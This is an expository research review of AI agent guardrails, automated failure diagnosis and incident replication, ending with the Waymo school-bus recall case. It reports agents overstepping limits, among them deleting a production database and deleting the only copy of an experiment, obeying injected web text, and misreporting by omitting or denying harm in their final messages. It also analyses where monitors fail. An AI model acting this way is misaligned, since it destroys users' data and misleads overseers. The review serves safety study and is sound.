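Ma and colleagues tested their program on a simulated household robot and an agent that executed Python code. For the robot, they used 52 unsafe runs and 48 safe ones. For the code agent, they used 91 unsafe runs from an existing benchmark and 100 safe ones generated by a language model. The model was prompted for harmless tasks that would not trigger the security conditions, which probably makes the safe code runs easier to tell from the unsafe ones than real work would be.

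| Rules or method | Code: precision | Code: recall | Household: precision | Household: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.327 |
| Language model that classifies runs | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.842 | 0.923 |
| Revision without the logic learner | 1.000 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.327 |
| Revised rules, main result | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.942 |
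| Revised rules, new tasks | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

Of the 68 code-agent runs that the original rules flagged, 31 were harmless. For the robot, the original rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of the 52 unsafe runs.

The main result overstates how good the revised rules are. The household scores cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, including those the program learned from. For the code agent, the error counts imply 48 unsafe runs in the test of the revised rules but only 38 in the tests of the other methods, so the methods were not tested on the same runs. The last row is a better guide because the program learned from 70% of the runs and Ma and colleagues tested the rules on the other 30%. The revised rules still did much better than the expert's on the robot's dangers. But this test used only about 30 household runs, and one more missed danger would have lowered recall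 by at least five percentage points.

The program ranks edits by F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of unsafe runs that the rules flag, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. On new tasks the revised rules scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the household. The language model that classified runs, after seeing only ten labelled examples, scored 0.813 and 0.881. The simpler method may therefore be as good for the robot, though the two did not face the same test runs.

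F1 gives missed dangers and false alarms the same weight, so it can favour the more harmful rules. On the code runs, the classifier missed 12 dangers and raised no false alarms, while the expert's rules missed one and raised 31. The break-even example puts the loss from a missed danger at 1,000 and the loss from a blocked safe action at 2. With those values, the total loss would be 12,000 for the classifier and 1,062 for the expert's rules, yet the classifier has the higher F1 (0.813 against 0.698). An operator who knows roughly how much loss each error causes should have the program minimise the total loss instead.

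Without the logic learner, F1 on the code runs used for learning fell from 0.98 to 0.20. F1 was 0.72 when the program could make only one edit at a time, since an edit that catches a missed danger may cause false alarms that a second edit has to remove. The whole search took 20 seconds on a laptop for the code agent and 12 seconds for the robot.

The labels must have taken far longer, but Ma and colleagues do not report how long, or who supplied them. At one minute per run, 291 labels would take just under five hours, about as long as the person spent watching Pong in Saunders and colleagues' experiment. In practice, Ma and colleagues expect the labels to come from users who approve or refuse an agent's actions anyway. Approval is a poor label, because most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. If a user approves a dangerous action that a rule had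 flagged, the program records a false positive and looks for an exception to the rule.

People can at least inspect written rules and correct such an exception. Ten practitioners compared the revised rules with the language model's explanations and rated how easily they could modify each. The rules averaged 4.8 out of 5 and the language model 2.7. One participant doubted that a small change to the model's instructions would leave its other decisions unchanged.

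### Generalising from a single report

A program can check whether a revision overcorrects a rule when it has hundreds of labelled runs, but not when it has only a single report. *AIR* gives examples of rules written by a language model that are too narrow or too broad. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave may miss other hazardous objects, while a warning that microwaves may cause fires also flags harmless uses.

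*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) writes a general rule at once but does not use it until enough user reports support it. Its guardrail (a common name for a shield in this field) is a language model that decides whether to allow or refuse a request, and it stays unchanged. At the end of each day, a larger language model turns the mistakes that users have reported into at most three general rules. One such rule allows people in confidential roles to share information that is already public. The guardrail reads the relevant rules before each decision, but it can still ignore them because they are text and not executable tests.

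For each policy, the program counts the reports that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c. It starts from the assumption that the policy's accuracy could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability. After the reports, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The program then calculates the level that the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, and the guardrail sees the policy only if this level is at least 0.55. Without contradictions, the level is

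0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

This gives 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.47 after three, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so the policy takes effect with the fifth report. The policy needs about seven supporting reports to take effect if one report contradicts it, and about 15 if five do.

The threshold protects against hasty generalisation but does not ensure that a policy is reliable, because the paper's guarantee is only that an active policy's expected error rate is at most 50%. Policies typically do better, and one with five supporting reports and no contradictions has an expected accuracy of 6/7, or 86%, if the reports are independent evidence.

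The default threshold is also the same however much harm a mistake does. If the guardrail has let an agent reveal a patient's records, waiting for five reports could allow four more leaks. To act on a single report, an operator would have to lower the threshold for refusals to 0.22. The system accepts separate thresholds for policies that refuse and policies that allow, but Kim and colleagues did not show that this helps.

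A policy can, however, pass the threshold with fewer than five reports about the same problem. For each new policy, the program counts every report from that day that calls for the same decision, whatever the report is about. If users report five leaks in one day and only one involves medical records, a new policy on medical records still starts with five supporting reports and takes effect the next day. The program also adds up the counts of similar policies when it merges them, so it can count the same report more than once.

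### Conflicting and wrong reports

Similar reported cases can require opposite decisions. In one example, people mostly found it acceptable for an agent to share that a friend had attended a public lecture if the lecture was an interfaith dialogue, but mostly unacceptable if a radical fringe group held the event. A single policy would be wrong for some of these cases. The program therefore looks for groups of similar cases with both labels and writes a pair of narrow rules for each group, using the features that differ between the cases.

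These narrow rules need no minimum number of reports. Two similar cases with opposite labels create a pair, so a single wrong report alongside a correct one can be enough. The guardrail receives the rules together with the counts for and against, and must select the one that fits.

Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful requests, with 50 or 60 requests a day. The table shows the final scores on separate test cases, averaged over the benchmarks. Each score is the mean of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse".

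| What the guardrail can consult | No wrong reports | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| A checklist updated after mistakes | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General policies without a threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| General policies with a threshold, plus narrow rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General policies did better than past cases when all reports were correct, and slightly worse when 20% were wrong. A wrong report stored as a single case affects the guardrail's decisions only in similar situations, but a policy based on it affects many more. The threshold limits this damage. With 20% wrong reports, the full system scored 0.854 without a threshold, 0.883 with a simpler test based on the share of reports that support a policy, and 0.917 with the threshold described above. The simpler test did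 less well because it gives the same score to one supporting report out of one as to 20 out of 20. With correct reports, the threshold made little difference, and most of the full system's advantage over general policies alone came from the narrow rules.

In these experiments, a program rather than users reported every mistake the guardrail made. It gave the correct label from the benchmark but reversed some labels at random to simulate errors. Real reports would probably be wrong in a more systematic way, because a user notices a needless refusal at once but may never learn that an agent has leaked their data. Users would then mostly ask the guardrail to allow more, and the threshold could not correct this because an unreported leak would not count as evidence against any policy.

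Kim and colleagues counted only the computation, not the time users need to notice and report a mistake. For each report, the larger model reads about 427 tokens (words or parts of words) and writes about 2,300, which is little computation if the resulting policy guides hundreds of decisions. Replacing it with a smaller model is not worth the saving, because the final score fell from 0.962 to 0.915 as poor policies affected many later decisions.

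### Exemptions stored with the prohibition

A rule's author can also write down in advance what the rule should not block. In *SHE*, Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026) store each safety rule as a record with fields for its trigger, the response, the reasons, the runs that led to it and the harmless behaviour it must not block. In one test, a user asked an agent to download the best note-taking app, and the agent tried to install one. The new rule blocks installations but still lets the agent recommend apps, compare them and point the user to the official app store. A new version of the safeguards replaces the old one only if it improves safety without reducing the number of completed tasks.

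The revisions drew on 15 tasks, each run with and without several kinds of attack, and the final test used 185 others. Attacks succeeded in 5.5% of cases after the revisions, compared with 8.6% before them and 34.6% without any safeguards. The share of tasks that the agent completed under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. The rules and their exemptions accounted for only part of these improvements, since the program also revised the agent's general instructions, its memory of past failures and its tool permissions. When Qu and colleagues restored the original rules but kept the other revisions, attacks succeeded in 6.4% of cases and the agent completed 47.2% of tasks.

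The language model GPT-5.5 wrote the revisions and also judged whether the agent had behaved safely, so no person labelled these runs. This matters in the app example, where the user had asked for a download and might well call the new rule a false positive.

### Guardrails that forecast consequences

Some guardrails use a language model to predict what an action will lead to, instead of checking the action against fixed conditions. This could catch dangers that no written rule covers. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that had no forecasts, agents that could request them, and agents whose every relevant action had to pass a forecast. If the predicted outcome was bad enough, the guardrail blocked the action and the agent had to propose another.

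The table compares the first and last of these arrangements. For office-type computer tasks, it shows safety and completion scores on a scale of 0 to 100. For simulated household tasks, it shows the percentage of runs that were both successful and confirmed as safe.

| Model | Office safety, no forecasts | Office safety, compulsory | Office completion, no forecasts | Office completion, compulsory | Safe household success, no forecasts | Safe household success, compulsory |
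|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

Compulsory forecasts made all four models safer in the office tasks, though two also completed noticeably less. In the household tasks, only one model benefited. Optional forecasts lowered office safety for two models and raised it slightly for the others. The agents requested them in at most 47% of office runs and 16% of household runs. Compulsory forecasts also multiplied the text the models processed by 6.3 in the office tasks and 3.2 in the household tasks. This extra computation was the only burden Zhao and colleagues counted. The safety judgements came from the benchmarks.

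The results were weak partly because the forecasts missed many dangers, especially those several steps ahead. Most actions are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time and still miss a large share of the risky ones.

The agents also made poor use of the forecasts they received. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The forecasts may still have been useful, because the guardrail used the original risk judgements to decide what to block, but the result suggests that the blocking produced the gain in safety, not the explanations. When they reversed the risk judgements as well, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. The guardrail was then blocking actions it should have allowed, which stopped most of the agent's work, and the agent broke few rules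 because it did very little, as in LavaGrid.

AutoSpec and LiSA have not been tested in this way. Their scores measure how well they sort recorded cases into safe and unsafe, but not what an agent does after a rule blocks it. Feldman and colleagues found that a drone barred from a dangerous region began to hit obstacles elsewhere. A language-model agent could likewise find another unsafe way to complete its task.

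Zhao and colleagues let Qwen's guardrail try each action in a copy of the environment first, so that it could judge the real outcome rather than a predicted one. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts, because later steps in the run still broke the rules.

A forecast of no risk can also give an agent false confidence. One agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before submitting it. The forecast predicted no violations, so the agent submitted the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded a breach of the access rules in that run.

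In another run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the first attempt and advised the agent to switch off the strip, but the simulator did not allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecast risk was 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. A fixed rule against pouring next to a live power strip would have blocked the second attempt too, because the strip was still on.

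## Automated failure analysis in place of an expert

The Mistake Analysis Entity finds the decisive mistake behind a failure and writes rules against it. In Shperberg and colleagues' highway experiment, a person filled this role, but a program could also do it.

People take a long time to find the mistake in a language-model agent's failed run. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators marked the decisive error in each of the 184 failed runs in the Who&When dataset. If an agent had searched the web, the annotators had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The work took 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run, and the annotators were still unsure of 15 to 30% of their answers.

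### Early mistakes and missing turning points

A run can go wrong long before it does any harm. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays a customer the wrong amount at step 40. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, the earliest step at which the run went off course, from the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. The origin here is step 5, but correcting the amount at step 40 would also have prevented the failure. A rule based on step 5, such as "Read the policy before paying a refund", covers a whole class of mistakes, while a rule about this customer's refund would rarely apply again.

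Some causes lie outside the run. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a chain of causes that leads from an agent's training and design, through its instructions and tools, to an error of understanding or judgement. If an agent obeys malicious text on a web page and sends out private data, the developer might have prevented the harm by filtering the text, or the operator by blocking the site.

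Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, meaning the first decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from a solution. A third annotator settled disagreements.

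| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found a first mistake | 343 | 779 |
| Annotators found no single mistake | 808 | 588 |

In the 588 failed runs without a decisive mistake (43% of all failures), the trouble built up gradually. An analyser that has to pick one step in such a run will pick an arbitrary one. In the 343 solved runs, by contrast, the agent made a real mistake but recovered, so a rule against that mistake would have prevented no failure.

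The failed computer-use runs had a median length of 24 steps, and the first mistake, when there was one, came at a median of step 7. The next step was wrong 5% of the time after a correct step and 58% of the time after a wrong one, so the record of a failure contains many errors that follow from an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. A program that wrote rules against the most common errors would mostly block the consequences of earlier mistakes.

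Many failures also go unnoticed and so never trigger an analysis. About 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended with a step that looked correct. An agent can also do damage while solving its task. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, but the benchmark still recorded a success. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs, three quarters of them irreversible. A keyword search missed 77% of these actions.

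### How often models find the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues gave the failed runs to six large language models. The table shows how often each model named the exact step of the first mistake, or a step within three of it.

| Model | Software, exact | Software, within 3 steps | Computer use, exact | Computer use, within 3 steps | Science, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
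| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |

The science runs were easier because they averaged only about ten steps, and they included just 38 failures. In the longer runs, every model found the exact step in less than a third of cases. Identifying a nearby step may be enough for a programmer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it can be useless for a safety rule, as in the driving example where the expert blames the braking instead of the earlier lane change.

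The human annotators agreed with each other fairly well on the step, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But at least for the science tasks, their screen also showed suggestions from language models, which may have brought their answers closer together.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on 1,904 runs with a label for each step. During training, they multiplied its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a model that marked every step correct would score 0. It would have scored 0.5 if they had averaged the two. Scout located first mistakes better than the large models, and it could also do so in the science tasks, which it had not been trained on.

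To test whether this helped agents, they had Scout choose among several attempts at the same task. The share of solved tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2% in computer use, from 75.6% to 78.0% in software engineering and from 50.1% to 53.2% in science. With Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing instead, the share was 84.3% in computer use and 75.8% in software engineering. Choosing among attempts in this way is suitable only when the failed ones do no lasting harm. It also produces no rule, so the agent may make the same mistake in its next task.

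Scout still depends on human labels. At the 27 minutes per run that Who&When required, labelling 1,904 runs would take about 870 hours, but once trained, a single model can examine any number of failures. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for individual steps as costly and often ambiguous, and proposes learning from failed runs without such labels.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

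A diagnosis can be tested without human labels if the run can be restarted partway through. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this approach.

1. A model reads the record of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. It knows that the run failed but not why.
2. The program restores the environment to its exact state before that step and carries out the replacement.
3. The original agent continues on its own until the end. The program repeats this five times.
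4. As a control, the program also restarts the agent five times from the same step with its original action.

The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action. The subtraction is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the program restarted runs at a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

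The test used 62 failures from the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents paid refunds, handled product recalls and wrote to customers. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three new attempts and rarely escaped after a restart.

| Model | Success after the correction | Gain over the control, in points | Runs fixed in all five continuations |
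|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 51.3 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | 48.4 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.3% | 48.4 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.5% | 47.1 | 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | 45.2 | 18 |
| GLM 5.3 | 49.0% | 45.2 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 42.9 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | 42.9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | 42.3 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.8% | 38.4 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.7% | 37.1 | 15 |
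| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | 36.1 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | 32.3 | 14 |

The ranking means little, because no difference between any two models is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At that setting, Haiku's gain rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, and some of those five may have needed more than one correction.

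Most of these models are newer than the ones Rahman and colleagues tested, but their higher numbers don't show that they are better at finding mistakes, because any step where one action can still save the run counts as correct in a replay. Canale and Soulis did not ask people to diagnose the same failures, so the test does not show how a human expert would have done. They distrust human labels as a standard. In some earlier collections, always naming the last step matches the label in 67 to 96% of cases. In their own test, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step reduced its gain from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

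One failure shows how much it matters which step is changed. An agent had paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries and then sent an incomplete email about them at step 43. Nine models each replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund at step 42, and none of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

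Replacing that email saved the run, but it wouldn't help with the next customer. In 419 of the diagnoses, the model made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a document or an order, with an average gain of 41 points. In 373 others, the model redid the faulty operation directly, with a gain of 47 points. The reading corrections scored slightly lower but would be easier to turn into a general rule. A replay tests only whether a correction works after a mistake, not how many safe actions a rule based on that correction would block.

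The same failures were used to test programs that step in before the harm. Five models watched runs without knowing how they would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a model could let the action pass or replace it, with only one replacement allowed per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.5 points and interfered with 2 of 25 runs that would have succeeded. GPT-6 Luna interfered with 8 of those 25, though the agents usually finished the task anyway. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 30.6 points when it watched, compared with 45.2 when it analysed the same failures afterwards. It often intervened too early and told the agent to read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards.

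### Causal tests on replicated incidents

Real incidents seldom come with a record complete enough to replay. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt them from public reports instead. In their system, ROGUE-AI, language models build an offline copy of the incident and a control that lacks only the reported cause. Agents then work on the same task in both, and ordinary program code checks whether the harm occurred. The effect of a hazard is

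P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

A coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database. According to the report, the agent was doing development work on the same database that the live site used. In the copy of this incident, running the tests wipes the live records, while in the control the tests use a temporary database.

The system built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Agents based on five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of the controls. At first, 51 replications produced no harm with any of the five models. Older or weaker models, longer sessions and missing product details reduced this number to 12. Most of the reports behind those 12 left out what had happened before the harmful step.

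Wang and colleagues also examined why the agents took the harmful step. They counted a factor as a cause only if changing it alone lowered the harm. If the change added text, it also had to lower the harm more than a neutral note of the same length did. The table gives the harm rates in the replications that each model had repeated most often.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range over the models |
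|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| User repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Task names the safe method | 17–60% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that stated both a fact and its consequence reduced harm to 1 of 40 sessions, compared with 58% for a note that stated only the fact. In the Replit case, the full note warned that the tests would drop the production database. The agents had often read evidence of the hazard without recognising the danger. In 164 harmful sessions across two models, the agent never named the hazard before it acted.

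Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents made little use of forecasts of danger. Those forecasts were guesses, whereas the notes in ROGUE-AI described a hazard known from an incident. Agents can still ignore a note, and the other four models caused harm more often than Sonnet despite the full warning. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, no model caused harm in 27 sessions. However, GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without this safeguard.

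The researchers also looked for causes in individual sessions. They cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and let the same model choose again five times, with one change at a time. At least one change removed the harm in 118 sessions, and more than one did so in 62 of those. The most common causes were that the task included a request for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent never saw the hazard (53). In 42 sessions, the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway.

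This test requires that the 95% confidence intervals not overlap. With five repeats, that happens only if all five unchanged attempts cause harm and none of the changed ones do, so the test will miss weaker causes. It will also miss two causes that are each enough to produce the harm, because removing one leaves the other in place.

The models that built the replications also made errors. To check their work, another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, and the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident recurred. In one sample, the automatic reviews and checks rejected all 8 faulty builds but also 11 of 18 sound ones. An analyser also can't rely on an agent's own report. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

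### Rules without human correction

*AIR* also turns the diagnosis into rules. It uses one kind of rule to detect incidents and another to block similar plans in future. GPT-5, a language model, always wrote the blocking rules. People wrote the detection rules in the main experiment, and GPT-5 wrote them in a second one, after seeing three human examples and some risky tasks. Nobody corrected the rules that GPT-5 wrote.

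The system detected 85% of incidents caused by a programming agent with GPT-5's detection rules and 96% with the human rules. The rates were 96% and 100% for a simulated household robot, and 89% and 94% for a browser agent. The next table shows how often the process ended with a blocking rule that prevented the same incident.

| Agent | People wrote the detection rules | GPT-5 wrote the detection rules |
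|---|---|---|
| Programming | 535 of 567 incidents (94%) | 507 of 557 (91%) |
| Household robot | 138 of 143 (97%) | 129 of 149 (87%) |
| Browser | 43 of 47 (91%) | 35 of 44 (80%) |

The figures for the programming agent must include blocking rules for some incidents that the detection rules had missed. For the other two agents, incidents that the system missed led to no new rules.

A few blocking rules covered many incidents. In a further test, the programming agent caused 54 incidents in 100 tasks. After the system wrote rules, the agent caused 6 incidents on the same tasks, and after a revision it caused none, with only nine rules. The household robot's incidents fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2, with 11 rules. Since the tasks were the same each time, the test shows that the rules prevent repeated incidents, but not how well they would work on new tasks.

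It also does not show how many safe actions the rules block. In a separate test with human-written detection rules, the system raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. Even for the household tasks, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 6%, and the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for other reasons. No such test covered the uncorrected rules. GPT-5 wrote some rules that were too narrow or too broad, and some instructions that no agent could follow, such as restoring a permanently deleted file. *AIR* concludes that people should check and correct the model's rules.

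### The price of a cheaper analyser

A program is much faster than a person. The system in *AIR* took between 36 and 94 seconds on average to write a blocking rule, depending on the agent, while the annotators of Who&When needed 27 minutes per run. At an assumed $100 an hour, each run would cost about $46, compared with $3.28 for a replication in ROGUE-AI, including the search for reports and the sessions with all five models. These figures cover different work, since the annotators marked an error but wrote no rule, and the cost breakdown for ROGUE-AI has no entry for the experiments that changed one thing at a time. Canale and Soulis report no prices, but their models read about 14,000 tokens per diagnosis and wrote between 1,400 and 42,000, not counting the ten continuations that test the diagnosis.

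A program with a lower fee than an expert can still be the worse choice if its rule blocks more safe actions. In the break-even example, the expert's fee is 500 and the rule gains 0.8 per episode. Suppose a program's fee is 5, but its rule blocks 0.3 safe actions per episode instead of 0.05, which reduces the gain to 0.3 per episode. The program's rule recovers its fee after 17 episodes and the expert's after 625, but over 10,000 episodes the program's rule has a net gain of 2,995 and the expert's 7,500. The program is the better choice only for runs of fewer than 990 episodes.

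Programs can also fail to recognise the dangers their rules should cover. In *AIR*, GPT-5 controlled the agent, judged whether an incident had happened and wrote the rule. If it cannot identify why an action is dangerous, it may fail at all three tasks. A human expert has blind spots too, but they are less likely to match the agent's.

People and programs can divide the work. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), a language model suggested where a search agent had gone wrong and gave its reasons, and annotators then confirmed, corrected or discarded the suggestions. If such a check cost 50 in the break-even example and made the program's rule as precise as the expert's, the net gain would be 7,945, more than with the expert or the program alone. But the person would have to examine each rule properly. A checker who approved rules as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands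 would add to the cost without removing any errors.

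## Driverless cars and AI agents after a failure in the field

After a failure, an operator can also forbid the whole activity until engineers have found the cause. This ban is a safety rule with a very broad condition. It needs no diagnosis and prevents nearly every repeat of the mistake, but almost everything it blocks is harmless. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, refused such a ban after its cars passed stopped school buses. Anthropic imposed one on itself after its AI agents took unintended actions on real websites.

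### Cars that stopped and then drove on

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and to remain stopped, and Georgia has a similar law. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for such a bus, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, opened an investigation in October. The incident also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The district found violations going back to the first week of classes in August.

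None of these cars had hit anyone. In Shperberg and colleagues' highway experiment, only a collision triggered a consultation, so under their scheme no expert would have looked at the problem yet. The bus cameras made an earlier diagnosis possible, but the mistake had recurred for weeks before anyone checked the recordings.

Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the company states that it tested a fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, along with other changes to how its cars handle stopped school buses. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to declare a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had the new software, so the recall was a formal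 admission of a defect and did not take them off the road.

The school district's staff served as domain experts. They lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the district also discussed collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". The district official who described the test said two or three more violations followed it.

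### The request for a ban at bus hours

On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. The hours were 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., according to the Texas television station KSAT (2025). Four days later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). In January the district repeated its request and said that it was exploring legal action, according to Blad (2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

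The hours add up to just over eight per school day and include both rush hours. Before the first cars received the correction, the district recorded 14 violations in about 11 weeks, or one every four school days. If a ban had prevented all of them, Waymo would have suspended its Austin service for about 32 hours for each violation prevented.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often a violation would hurt a child. Suppose Waymo has 100 cars in the city, each earns $20 an hour, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million. Thirty-two hours without service would then cost $64,000, and the ban would pay for itself if more than about one violation in 160 were fatal. The available record doesn't show whether the true rate is higher or lower. Austin had documented 23 violations by late January, none with a collision, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with a collision in up to 12%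 of cases. In one of the 23 violations, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

A ban would also have prevented less harm than these figures suggest, because some passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers. Human drivers in Austin had been passing school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. Waymo says its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but comparing totals cannot confirm this, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

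The break-even calculation treats harm and lost work as losses to the same party. In Austin, the students bore the risk without a ban, while Waymo kept the fares it would have lost under one. Waymo and the students could therefore disagree about a ban even if they used the same figures.

Narrower restrictions were also possible, such as keeping a car away from streets where a school bus is due, or having it stay where it is until the bus moves off. In another case, Waymo did restrict its cars before it had a precise fix. After one of them drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, the company removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Regulators can also impose a broad rule when a precise one doesn't work well enough. In June 2026, Waymo recalled cars because they could enter sections of road closed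 for construction. In November, California barred the company from the state's freeways after such incidents, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026).

How a restriction takes effect also matters, because a car that stops can do harm. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. A ban at fixed hours avoids this problem because the cars can return to their depot before it starts.

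### Violations before and after the update

The district's counts allow a rough comparison. The numbers of school weeks are estimates that leave out the Thanksgiving and winter holidays.

| Period | School weeks | Violations in Austin | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to 5 November 2025 | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 20 November | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20 November to late January 2026 | 6 | 4 | 0.7 |

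The five violations in the middle row alarmed the district because Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. But the company was installing the correction until 17 November, so some of the five cars may not have had it. The last row is a better test, and it shows about half the original rate. If the update had changed nothing, a drop at least this large would still happen by chance almost one time in five. If the count starts on 5 November, the date of Waymo's assurance, the rate is 1.1 per week, hardly less than before.

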